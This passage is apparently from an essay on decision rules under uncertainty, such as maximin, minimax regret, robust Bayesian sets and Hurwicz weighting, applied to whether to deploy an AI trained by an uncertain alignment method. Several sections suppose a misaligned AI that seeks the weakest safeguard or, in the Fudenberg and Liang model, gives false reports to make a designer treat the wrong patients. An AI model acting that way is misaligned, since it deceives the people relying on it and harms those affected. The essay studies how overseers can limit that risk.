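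Call a decision function Bayesian if it maximizes expected value under some prior. Wald proved in his complete class theorem of 1947 that, under suitable conditions, for any decision function that is not Bayesian there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well in every world. For example, suppose option E pays 60 in world 1 and 35 in world 2. No single option in the table beats it in both worlds, but no value of *p* makes it best. The theorem then implies that something else is at least as good in both worlds. Tossing a coin between B and C is better in both, paying on average 65 in world 1 and 40 in world 2.

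The theorem is somewhat reassuring for Bayesians, since it means a sensible evaluator never needs to choose an option that isn't best under some prior. But A, B and C are each best under some prior, so the evaluator can't use the theorem to choose between them. Wald treated priors as mathematical tools and denied that his results assumed any real prior existed.

### Real opponents

Maximin is much easier to defend when somebody is trying to make things go badly. After John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their theory of games in 1944, Wald noticed that his problem had the same form as a two-person zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In Wald's game, the statistician picks a decision function and Nature picks the state of the world.

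Suppose the evaluator really has such an opponent, who sees which option the evaluator has chosen and then chooses the true world. If the evaluator chooses A, the opponent chooses world 2 and the payoff is 0. If the evaluator chooses B, the payoff is 30, and if C, it is 50. Each option will yield its worst payoff, so someone who maximizes expected value also chooses C. Maximin involves no special pessimism in this case, because it accurately forecasts what the opponent will do.

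This depends on the opponent moving second. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, gives a small example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 1 |

If the opponent moves second, row 1 yields 2 and row 2 yields 1, so the decision-maker should choose row 1. The opponent then chooses column 1. But if column 1 had been the true column all along, row 2 would have yielded 4. If the opponent has to choose without seeing the decision-maker's move, the decision-maker can do better by choosing at random, taking row 1 with probability 3/4, which yields 2.5 on average in either column.

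The evaluator's choice has no effect on which world is the true one, so Nature is unlike an opponent who moves second. Wald acknowledged that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the statistician's risk, but thought that, since Nature's choice is unknown, it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. This argument is weaker than the one about real opponents, because not knowing which world is true is no reason to think that the answer depends on one's choice.

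An evaluator may still face real opponents within a world. Thieves can study the SmartVault's defences, and in world 2 a capable AI could look for the weakest safeguard and attack that one. The figure of 30 for option B in world 2 should therefore already assume that the AI does the most damaging thing the safeguards allow. This justifies worst-case reasoning about what the AI would do in world 2, but not about whether world 2 is the true one. (Whether training itself behaves like an opponent is a separate question.)

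### A remote world can decide the choice

Another possibility is the rival world, in which another developer is about to release a dangerous AI whatever the evaluator does. Having an AI of one's own limits the damage slightly, and the ordinary method helps most because it imposes the fewest restrictions.

| Option | World 1 | World 2 | Rival world | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary method | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
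| B: hardened method | 80 | 30 | 15 | **15** |
| C: do not deploy | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The maximin choice is now B, and it would be B even if the rival world had a probability of one in a million. If the evaluator gives it that probability and is 80 per cent sure of world 2, the expected values of A, B and C are about 20, 40 and 50, so C is best. Maximin still requires the evaluator to deploy an AI they distrust, because of a world they regard as almost impossible and in which their choice hardly matters.

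If the evaluator may choose at random, the maximin choice is A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7, which yields about 17 on average in the worst case. The oddity is explicit in the corresponding least favourable prior, which gives the rival world a probability of 6/7 and world 1 a probability of zero.

Not deploying has a worst case too, so maximin does not necessarily favour inaction, though people often think it does. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) reports a similar criticism of strong precautionary principles in environmental policy, which is that they consider only one kind of worst case and overlook the risks that come with every policy. If the evaluator includes far-fetched stories about deployment but no equally far-fetched ones about restraint, option C will look safer than it is.

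Following the rule can also cost a lot of money, even when the list of worlds is not in dispute. Sniedovich describes five possible projects for protecting a public facility from natural disasters. The strongest costs $12 million and prevents all damage. The next strongest costs $6 million and prevents all damage in four of the five scenarios, but allows $7 million of damage in the most severe one. Minimax selects the strongest project because its highest total cost is $12 million instead of $13 million. Compared with the next strongest, it saves $1 million in one scenario and costs an extra $6 million in each of the others. Sniedovich compares this to an insurance premium, and thinks the rule is sensible only where it makes sense to rank options by their worst cases. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether they are in such a situation.

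The evaluator could exclude worlds as remote as the rival world, but this would reintroduce judgements of probability, as it does with the worst-case standard.

### When every option has a catastrophic world

Suppose now that each option leads to catastrophe in some world. The ordinary method does so in world 2, the hardened method if the human simulator can get past the extra safeguards, and not deploying if the rival's AI turns out to be uncontrollable. If each of these outcomes is worth −1000, all three options have the same worst payoff and maximin cannot rank them, even if one has an even chance of catastrophe and another has one chance in a million.

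Alignment researchers could easily end up in this position, because they are good at thinking of ways things could fail. The more possible worlds they include, the more likely it is that every option is catastrophic in at least one of them.

The worst-case standard gives a different answer in such cases. Sniedovich describes a version of maximin in which an option scores 1 in a world if it meets some requirement there and 0 if it doesn't. An option is admissible only if it scores 1 in every world, and if no option is admissible, the problem has no solution. This is essentially the worst-case standard, with "does not fail" as the requirement. The standard does not rank the methods that fail, even if one leads to a stolen diamond and another to human extinction.

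A researcher can respond by looking for another method, but someone who has to act today must still choose an option. Under maximin, that person should choose the option with the least bad worst case, which may well be a method that fails the standard. In the table with the rival world, if failure means a payoff below 20, every option fails, but maximin still selects B. Accepting maximin therefore gives no particular reason to refuse every method that fails in some world.

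One way to break the ties, which Sniedovich discusses, is to rank options by the share of worlds in which they meet the requirement, so that 80 per cent beats 25 per cent. Another is to compare the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. But both tie-breakers, like the central prior, depend on how finely the evaluator divides the worlds. Splitting world 2 into ten versions gives the ordinary method ten failures instead of one, even though nobody has learned anything new.

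### Savage's regret

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and measured loss differently, as the amount by which an option's payoff in a given world falls short of the best payoff available in that world. This is usually called regret, and minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
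| A: ordinary method | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B: hardened method | 20 | 20 | **20** |
| C: do not deploy | 50 | 0 | 50 |

So minimax regret selects B, while maximin selects C. The two rules are easy to confuse because they agree in many statistical problems. Wald set the loss from a correct decision at zero, which makes loss and regret equal. Loss and regret differ when some worlds are worse than others whatever one does.

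The rival world doesn't change the choice this time. The best payoff there is 20, so the regrets are only 0, 5 and 10. A bad world affects minimax regret only if the choice makes a large difference in it.

Regret also makes better use of evidence. Suppose a free audit of the model's internals can tell a direct translator from a human simulator, but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The evaluator could use the ordinary method if the audit finds a direct translator, and decline to deploy if it finds a human simulator. This plan is worth

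- 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 in world 1
- 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45 in world 2.

Its regret is 5 in both worlds, much lower than 20. In expected value it beats all three original options for any *p* between 0.1 and 0.9. But under maximin it loses to C, because its worst payoff is 45 and C's is 50. An audit that was right 99 per cent of the time would raise the worst payoff to 49.5 and still lose, and a perfect one would only tie. This is probably the most damaging example against applying maximin to alignment, where progress depends on finding imperfect evidence that separates the two worlds.

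Savage thought that an individual always has some personal probabilities and so doesn't need Wald's rule, but that a group might. For example, a panel of evaluators might disagree completely about *p*. A member who is sure of world 1 would think that C wastes 50, and a member who is sure of world 2 would think that A wastes 50, but no member would think that B wastes more than 20.

People disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret is the cautious rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might be useless. The lake's death is valued at −12 and the chemical's harm to land animals at −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, against −17 for adding the chemical. Minimax regret favours adding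 the chemical, because its largest regret is 5, against 7 for doing nothing. Hansson holds that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, so he would do nothing. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that would be lost by being cautious.

### What each rule gives up

Minimax regret has its own problem, which is that adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones. Suppose a colleague proposes option D, a method designed on the assumption that ordinary training yields human simulators. Its payoff is 0 in world 1 and 90 in world 2. The best payoff in world 2 is now 90 instead of 50, so the largest regrets become 90 for A, 60 for B, 50 for C and 100 for D. An evaluator who would have chosen B now chooses C, even though D ranks last. In a field where people propose new methods every month, the evaluation of an old method could keep changing because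 of proposals that nobody would adopt.

The mathematician John Milnor studied such trade-offs in *Games Against Nature* (1951), by listing conditions that a rule for choosing without probabilities might satisfy and working out which rules satisfy which. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate and extend his results. Maximin and minimax regret have several conditions in common:

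- **Ordering:** the rule ranks all the options, without cycles.
- **Symmetry:** the names of the worlds and options don't matter.
- **Domination:** an option that is better in every world ranks higher.
- **Continuity:** a ranking that holds all the way along a series of ever smaller changes to the payoffs also holds at the end of it.
- **Column duplication:** listing a world twice changes nothing.
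- **Convexity:** choosing at random between two equally good options is no worse than choosing either.

Maximin and minimax regret also differ on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option never changes the ranking of the others. Maximin satisfies it, but minimax regret does not, as option D shows. Minimax regret satisfies only a weaker version, which covers added options that are not uniquely best in any world.

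The other condition, independence, concerns risks that the evaluator can't influence. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the evaluator's choice takes effect. If it lands tails, the payoff is 0 in world 1 and 100 in world 2, whichever option they chose. Averaging over the toss gives

| Option | World 1 | World 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | **50** |
| B | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| C | 25 | 75 | 25 |

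Maximin now selects A, which it previously ranked last. Once the coin has landed heads, the original table applies and maximin selects C. An evaluator who follows the rule would therefore plan to choose A but then want C, even though they learned nothing about the worlds from the toss. Minimax regret satisfies independence and selects B both before and after the toss. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend maximin by pointing out that full independence ignores hedging. Before the toss, A offsets a risk that the evaluator already bears.

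An expected-value maximizer satisfies both conditions but violates one of the shared ones. If the worlds have unequal probabilities, relabelling them can change the ranking, so symmetry fails. If they have equal probabilities, listing a world twice doubles its weight, so column duplication fails. Milnor's conditions therefore don't prove that maximin is right. Symmetry is justified only if the evaluator has no reason to treat one world as more probable than another, and an evaluator who has read the experiments on generalisation has some reason to do so.

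Puppe and Schlag also show that if everything achievable in the bad worlds is worse than everything achievable in the good ones, Milnor's conditions for maximin, including symmetry, are equally consistent with ignoring the bad worlds and applying maximin to the rest. So an evaluator who accepts those conditions need not base the choice on a world where disaster is certain and the choice affects only its size. This exception doesn't apply to the rival world, because its payoffs of 10 to 20 are better than what the ordinary method yields in world 2.

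### Rawls, Harsanyi and Gardiner

The best-known argument for using maximin in special circumstances comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which institutions people would choose if they did not know what position they would have in society. He thought that they would use maximin, and so would favour the institutions under which the worst-off do best. He did not recommend the rule in general. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, lists the three features that, for Rawls, make it plausible:

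1. People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
2. They care "very little, if anything" about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options they reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The economist John Harsanyi argues against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). He imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. They would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, they should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, they could never cross a street or get married. Harsanyi's basic objection is that the rule makes behaviour depend entirely on unlikely events, however small their probability. He adds that anyone who follows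 it is acting as if the worst outcome had a probability of one or nearly one, and that it leads to reasonable choices only where expected value would lead to much the same ones.

The complaint about unlikely events seems right, and it also applies to the rival world. But "one or nearly one" is an exaggeration. In the catastrophic table, the choice between options A and C has the same structure as the choice between Chicago and New York. C has the higher expected value whenever the probability of world 2 is above about 4.5 per cent, so someone who refuses option A may just think that the chance of disaster is one in ten.

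Sunstein disputes a related argument, that real uncertainty doesn't exist because people's choices always reveal some probabilities. He says one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but it doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds. He rejects the common objection that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that objection presupposes known probabilities. He takes more seriously the objection that pure uncertainty is rare, since regulators can often say at least that a risk lies between, for instance, 1 and 5 per cent.

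The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle in 2006. He imagines a choice between two options with unknown odds. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second, and Gardiner thinks the three conditions explain why. He adds a fourth condition, that the outcomes considered must be realistic. *There is no core to precaution* replies that no single decision rule can capture what people mean by precaution. Gardiner's conditions are still a useful test of whether maximin suits the evaluator's problem.

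**Unknown probabilities.** The evaluator partly meets this condition. Nobody has a reliable figure for *p*, but the evaluator may not need one. In the catastrophic table, option B has the highest expected value for any *p* between about 2 and 60 per cent. If the evidence shows only that *p* is between 5 and 50 per cent, the evaluator can still choose B, whereas maximin would wrongly select C.

It is doubtful that the condition of **little interest in further gains** is met. Option C guarantees 50 and option B might give 80, so the condition holds only if the difference hardly matters. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a stricter reading, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. The permanent disempowerment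 of humanity is plausibly one of them. But the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, and not deploying guarantees very little if a rival's AI could cause the same disaster.

**Unacceptable alternatives.** Option A meets this condition in the catastrophic table, but Option B does not, because its worst outcome there is 30. The conditions therefore support rejecting the ordinary method but give no reason to prefer C to B.

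**Realistic outcomes.** Gardiner's principle covers only realistic outcomes, so it conflicts with the worst-case standard, which also counts improbable failures. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has judged its probability to be very low. People can wrongly dismiss an outcome or wrongly treat one as realistic. Gardiner named genetically modified crops as a good case for his principle, and Sunstein thinks the example now looks badly out of date.

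## Robust Bayesian analysis and weighting the worst case

An evaluator can often give a range for the probability of world 2, such as 5 to 50 per cent. Robust Bayesian analysis works with this range, whereas maximin doesn't use it and ordinary expected value needs a single number. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the approach as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

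### Replacing one prior with a set

The statistician I. J. Good held that people's probabilities are rarely precise, so a set of priors may describe someone's beliefs better than any single prior. James Berger later based a general test of statistical conclusions on this idea. Lavine (1987) quotes Berger's position in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* that an answer is good only if it is close to what a Bayesian would get from any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data.

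To apply the test, the evaluator lists the priors that seem reasonable, finds the best option under each, and checks whether it is always the same. Let *p* again be the probability of world 2. In the first version of the table, the best option changes from A to B at 0.4 and from B to C at 0.6. If the reasonable values run from 0.05 to 0.3, A is best under all of them, so people who disagree about *p* within that range would still choose the same option. If the values run from 0.3 to 0.5, A is best below 0.4 and B is best above it. The evaluator then knows that the decision depends on whether *p* is above or below 0.4, which is a much narrower question than what *p* is.

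Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes two ways to understand a set of priors. In Bayesian robustness, each prior in the set should be one that a sensible person could hold. In the theory of upper and lower probabilities, only the set as a whole has to make sense, so it is "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors". Individual priors may be bizarre, since they are used only to set the upper and lower probabilities.

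The set of priors must be large enough to reflect the evaluator's uncertainty, but a very large set is seldom useful. Pericchi notes that when the set includes every possible prior, the resulting probabilities usually range from 0 to 1. Sometimes, though, a conclusion holds under every prior, which makes it hard to dispute. Pericchi's example is a 1987 proof by Berger and Thomas Sellke that p-values, a standard measure of statistical significance, are not evidence for or against a precise hypothesis. The evaluator can't draw such a conclusion here, because A, B and C are each best under some prior.

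A stable answer is also not always a good one. Mendoza and Gutierrez Pena (2010) observe that a procedure that gives the same result for very different distributions would count as robust under a technical definition from the statistician Peter Huber, though "completely insensitive" might be a better description. Option C is worth 50 whatever *p* is, which makes its value easy to state but is not a reason to choose it.

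### Choosing by the worst prior

So far the analysis only gives a range of expected values. For example, if *p* is between 0.3 and 0.5, option A has an expected value between 50 and 70. The analysis becomes pessimistic only if the evaluator then ranks A by the lower bound, 50.

A rule that does this is Gamma-maximin, or Gamma-minimax when outcomes are losses. Gamma (Γ) is the traditional symbol for the set of priors. The rule is to choose the option *a* for which

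min over π in Γ of E_π(*a*)

is as large as possible, where E_π(*a*) is the expected value of *a* under the prior π. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, points out that with every possible prior in the set this becomes Wald's maximin. With only one prior in the set, it becomes ordinary expected value. (Gilboa and Schmeidler later gave axioms for it.)

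E-admissibility, which Troffaes credits to Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a less committal alternative. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the set. The evaluator may choose any E-admissible option, and the criterion doesn't rank them.

| Range of *p* | E-admissible options | Gamma-maximin choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.3 | A | A |
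| 0.3 to 0.5 | A, B | B |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | A, B, C | C |

Gamma-maximin can also select an option that is not E-admissible. Troffaes considers bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent. Four of them are enough to show the problem:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 |
| On tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
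| Sure thing | 2.35 | 2.35 | **2.35** |

Gamma-maximin selects the sure thing. But at least one of the other bets has an expected value of 2.4 or more whatever the probability of heads, so nobody with a single prior would take the sure thing. Choosing the mixed bet with probability 0.8 and the bet on tails with probability 0.2 gives an average of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Troffaes also mentions that as a person learns more and the set of priors shrinks, the set of E-admissible options can only shrink too. Gamma-maximin, by contrast, usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance, so its recommendation looks equally firm however little the person knows.

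E-admissibility can permit too much. Suppose *p* is between 0.01 and 0.5 in the catastrophic table. Option A is best at 0.01, where it is worth 89 and B 79.5, so A is E-admissible. But at 0.5, A is worth −450 and B 55, and most people would want a rule that counts this against A. One compromise is to apply Gamma-maximin only to the E-admissible options. This would select B here and the mixed bet in the coin example.

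### Withholding a share of belief

The verdict of any of these rules depends on the set, so the evaluator needs a way to construct one. A common method starts from a best-guess prior, π₀, and allows for its being wrong. Let the contamination weight, ε, be the share of belief that the evaluator withholds from π₀. The set then contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εφ,

where φ can be any prior at all. Pericchi describes ε as the assessed amount of error in the base prior. Huber had used the same device for data in the 1960s, treating most measurements as draws from a well-behaved distribution and a small share as gross errors of any kind.

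The lowest expected value of an option under these priors follows in three steps:

1. Expected value is an average, so the expected value under a mixture of two priors is the same mixture of the two expected values: E_π(*a*) = (1 − ε)E_π₀(*a*) + εE_φ(*a*).
2. The term with π₀ is the same for every prior in the set, so only φ can lower the total.
3. Since φ can be any prior, the lowest possible E_φ(*a*) is the worst outcome of *a*.

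Therefore

lowest expected value = (1 − ε) × (expected value under π₀) + ε × (worst outcome).

When ε is 0, this is ordinary expected value, and when ε is 1, it is maximin.

Suppose the evaluator's best guess for *p* is 0.1. The expected values are then 90 for A, 75 for B and 50 for C, and the worst outcomes are 0, 30 and 50. The formula gives 90 − 90ε for A, 75 − 45ε for B and 50 for C.

| ε | A: ordinary method | B: hardened method | C: do not deploy |
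|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **90** | 75 | 50 |
| 0.2 | **72** | 66 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 54 | **57** | 50 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 48 | **50** |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | **50** |

Let ε be the share of belief the evaluator withholds. Method A, the ordinary method, ranks first if ε is below 1/3, B ranks first between 1/3 and 5/9, and C ranks first above 5/9. An evaluator who withheld a quarter of their belief would therefore still use A.

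The catastrophic table leaves much less room for error. Even if the best guess for *p* is only 0.01, the formula gives 89 − 1089ε for A and 79.5 − 49.5ε for B, so B beats A once ε exceeds about 0.009. The evaluator would prefer A, the ordinary method, only if they put more than 99 per cent of their belief in a best guess that is already optimistic. C overtakes B only once ε reaches about 0.6.

### Where the formula improves on maximin, and where it fails

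Maximin rejected the plan based on an audit that is right nine times in ten. With a best guess of 0.1, that plan has an expected value of 90 and a worst outcome of 45, so the formula gives 90 − 45ε. This is higher than for any of the original options whenever ε is above 0 and below 8/9. An evaluator with serious doubts about their prior can therefore still use imperfect evidence.

The rival world, which made maximin select B, also loses most of its influence. If the best guess assigns a probability of one in a million to the rival world and 80 per cent to world 2, C remains the choice until ε exceeds 2/3.

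A problem arises when a remote world contains a catastrophe. If we add world 3, where hardening fails too, to the catastrophic table, A and B both score −1000 there and so have the same worst outcome. If the best guess gives world 3 practically no probability, the formula gives 89 − 1089ε for A and 79.5 − 1079.5ε for B, so A is ahead for every ε below 1. Hardening now seems worthless, even though it still prevents the catastrophe in world 2. The second half of the formula counts only the single worst outcome, so an option that fails in one remote world scores no better in that half than an option that fails in many likelier ones.

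The remedy is to restrict which distributions φ can be. Pericchi mentions that statisticians often do this, for instance by allowing only distributions with a single peak. The evaluator could require φ to put no more than a tenth of its probability on world 3. The lowest expected value for option B under φ is then −73 instead of −1000 (one tenth of −1000 plus nine tenths of 30), while for A it is still −1000. B now wins when ε is between about 0.01 and 0.19. This result is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about how probable world 3 is compared with world 2, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

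There is also a danger in choosing the worst prior after seeing the data. Suppose the AI produces a detailed test record to which the evaluator's best guess had given a probability of one in a thousand. That is nothing unusual, since almost any detailed record is improbable beforehand. With ε at only 0.01, φ could put all its probability on a dangerous world in which exactly this record was certain to occur. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that world is now

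0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

One per cent of doubt has become 91 per cent, and a different record would have led to the same result with a different invented world. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, call this sensitivity "brittleness" and think it is inherent in methods that compute the worst prior for the specific data observed. Requiring every model to give the data about the same probability prevents it, but then the data cannot favour one model over another. Relaxing the requirement makes learning possible but brings the brittleness back.

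The breaker in ARC's game also constructs worlds to fit an existing record. This is a fair way to find out what the record doesn't rule out, but it doesn't show that the record makes the invented world probable.

### Two older ways of limiting the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between Wald's rule and a guessed prior. The decision-maker first finds the best achievable worst case and decides how far below it they will go. They then choose the option within that limit that has the highest expected value under the guessed prior.

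In the first table, option C has the best worst case, at 50. With a tolerance of 20, the evaluator may consider B and C, and if their guess for *p* is 0.1, they choose B. With a tolerance of 50, they choose A. If the audit is available, a tolerance of 5 is enough to allow the plan based on it, which has an expected value of 90. In the catastrophic table, the evaluator would need a tolerance of 1,050 to consider A.

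Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, built on this work. He imagined someone who has combined all their evidence into a best-guess prior but still regards a number of other priors as reasonable. If ρ is their confidence in the best guess, they score each option by

ρ × (expected value under the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value under any reasonable prior).

This rule has the same form as the one with a central prior that Gajdos and colleagues later proposed. It matches the contamination formula with ε equal to 1 − ρ if every prior counts as reasonable, and is less pessimistic otherwise. Suppose the best guess for *p* is 0.1, the reasonable values run from 0 to 0.3, and ρ is one half. In the first table, A then scores 80 and B scores 70, so the evaluator chooses A. Under the contamination formula with ε at one half, A scores 45 and B scores 52.5, so the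 evaluator chooses B.

Ellsberg anticipated the objection that this rule counts the worst possibilities twice, since the best guess already gives them the weight that the evidence supports. His cautious decision-maker answers that they would back their best guess if the bet were for pennies, but that when the stakes are high they also want to know how much they could reasonably expect to lose. The rule leads them to options whose expected value does not depend much on which reasonable prior is right. Following it violates one of Savage's axioms, but Ellsberg thought a careful person might accept that violation.

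 He wrote that choosing by maximin alone would "ignore entirely those probability judgments for which there is evidence".

Ellsberg also noticed that his rule favours familiar policies over new ones, because people usually think they know the odds of what they already do. He warned that this confidence may rest on "ignoring some treacherous possibilities". Option C is the evaluator's familiar policy, and its guarantee of 50 may also depend on ignoring such possibilities.

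### How anyone could set epsilon

Epsilon is not the probability of any particular world. If the evaluator has evidence that world 2 is likelier than they thought, they should change their best guess. Ellsberg treats confidence as a separate judgement about how much the evidence as a whole is worth. The amount of evidence is a poor guide to this, since a lot of it can be unreliable, irrelevant or contradictory. He suggests checking whether the information is scanty or conflicting, whether people's expectations differ widely, and whether they express little confidence in their own estimates. His examples of ambiguous matters include the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Evaluating a new alignment method may involve both.

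It would be more objective to count how often earlier best guesses about training were badly wrong. The experiments by Hunter and colleagues suggest that this rate would not be tiny, since even the best predictor of side effects was far from perfect. But the rate would probably be too high to use as ε, because the formula gives all of ε to the worst world on the list, and the truth is not always that bad when a guess about training is wrong.

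Often the evaluator doesn't need an exact figure. In the first table they only have to decide whether ε is above or below 1/3, and reasonable people could disagree about that. In the catastrophic table the threshold is 0.009, and hardly anyone who has read the research on generalisation could claim that ε is below it. Hodges and Lehmann's version may be easier still, because its tolerance for a worse worst case is in the same units as the outcomes, and people can discuss it without mentioning priors.

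### Hurwicz's weighting of best and worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that a decision-maker could look at the best case as well as the worst. If α is the weight on the worst case, an option is worth

α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome).

This requires no best-guess prior. In the first table it gives 100 − 100α for A, 80 − 50α for B and 50 for C. The thresholds are the same as for *p*, because there are only two worlds and world 2 is never better than world 1 for A or B, so the weight on the worst case enters the scores just as the probability of world 2 would. With more worlds the rule is cruder than expected value, since it ignores everything between the extremes. If two methods have the same best and worst outcomes, one that fails in a single world out of 100 gets the same score as one that fails in 99.

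One can also apply the rule to a set of priors, by weighting an option's lowest and highest expected values. *Preferences with changing ambiguity aversion* (Xue, 2017) studies a version in which the weight can differ between options. This version fits experimental evidence that people mind ambiguity less when an option's baseline payoff is higher. Xue also shows that one cannot infer a unique weight from choices, because a larger set of priors with a different weight can produce the same ranking.

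In the evaluator's table, suppose one evaluator thinks *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8 and always uses the worst prior, so they value A at 20, B at 40 and C at 50. A colleague who allows every value of *p* from 0 to 1 but puts a weight of 0.8 on the worst case arrives at the same three numbers. They would make the same choices, although only the first looks like a pure pessimist. A weight on the worst case therefore means little without the range of *p* that determines the worst case.

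### Relying on an AI that might be misaligned

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) applies this kind of weighting to a problem close to the evaluator's. A designer must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. An AI could help by reporting how patients' attributes relate to their need for treatment, but it may be aligned and want to help the designer, or misaligned and want to do harm. The designer cannot tell which, and controls only which attributes the AI can use.

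The designer can check the AI's report against existing data. Fudenberg and Liang call a distribution admissible if it agrees with those data on how common each attribute is and what share of patients need treatment. The true distribution and the AI's report must both be admissible. The designer then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment.

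In their main example, 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the designer gives the AI an attribute that splits the population into groups of 40 and 60 per cent.

- **Best case.** The smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI says so. The designer treats them and gets 0.4.
- **Worst case.** The smaller group again consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in it does, and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report agrees with the data. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.
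- **No reliance.** Fewer than half of all patients need treatment, so without the AI the designer treats nobody and gets 0.

If the worst case gets weight α, full reliance is worth 0.4(1 − α) − 0.6α = 0.4 − α. If the only alternative is no reliance, full reliance is better whenever α is below 0.4. Fudenberg and Liang note that one can interpret α as the probability that the AI is misaligned, in which case the designer is maximizing expected value.

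The designer can also rely on the AI partially, by giving it an attribute that singles out just under 20 per cent of patients. The AI can no longer trick the designer into treating the larger group, because half of that group would be more than 40 per cent of the population, and the designer would notice. At most about 20 per cent of patients can then be treated, rightly or wrongly.

| Policy | Best case | Worst case | Value | Best of the three when |
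|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reliance | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 − α | α is below 1/3 |
| Partial reliance | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4α | α is between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| No reliance | 0 | 0 | 0 | α is above 1/2 |

These policies are the corners of what Fudenberg and Liang call the efficient frontier, the set of best-case and worst-case pairs in which the designer cannot improve one figure without lowering the other. A designer with a weight of 0.45 would reject the AI if the choice were all or nothing, but does better by using it for a fifth of the patients.

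When there are several groups of patients, the designer limits the AI in one group after another as α rises. Fudenberg and Liang describe a hospital with two groups, in which 65 and 52 per cent of patients need treatment. By their formula, the hospital should start limiting the AI in the 65 per cent group when α reaches 1/8, letting it affect the treatment of at most 30 per cent of those patients. In the 52 per cent group, the safe limit is only 4 per cent, and imposing it gives up nearly all the benefit, so the hospital should wait until α is about 0.48. When α exceeds 1/2, the hospital should stop using the AI altogether.

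The worst case in this model combines a hostile AI with a hostile Nature, which arranges the facts so that the AI can do the most damage. As with Wald's game, it is hard to see why Nature should be hostile. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Liang therefore give Nature its own weight, β, on the adverse case, and solve the problem when fewer than a third of patients need treatment. Their result implies that full reliance on the AI beats no reliance exactly when α + β is less than 1. For someone fairly optimistic about the attributes, with β at 0.3, full reliance is better whenever α is below 0.7. If the attributes are probably useless, even an honest AI offers little benefit, and a small chance of misalignment is enough to make full reliance worse than none.

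Better knowledge of the attributes helps too. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment, and the designer can pick attributes that may prove a patient needs treatment but can never rule it out. Even if a misaligned AI points to the wrong patients, some of them will need treatment anyway, which limits the damage. The designer should then rely on the AI to some extent until α reaches about 0.71, rather than 0.5.

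The model covers a single decision and an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned. Its worst case is also mild, since the designer loses at most about as much as they could have gained. In general, if relying on an AI gains *b* in the best case and loses *l* in the worst, and not relying on it yields 0, reliance is better when α is below *b*/(*b* + *l*). In the treatment example, this threshold is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4. If the potential loss were a thousand times the potential gain, it would be about 0.001.

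### A weight or a veto

The threshold of 0.001 is this low because of the size of the loss, so it differs from the worst-case standard even though almost any doubt would be enough to reject the AI. Safeguards that cut the loss to ten times the gain would raise the threshold to about 0.09. Under the worst-case standard, the same safeguards would make no difference if the reduced loss were still a failure.

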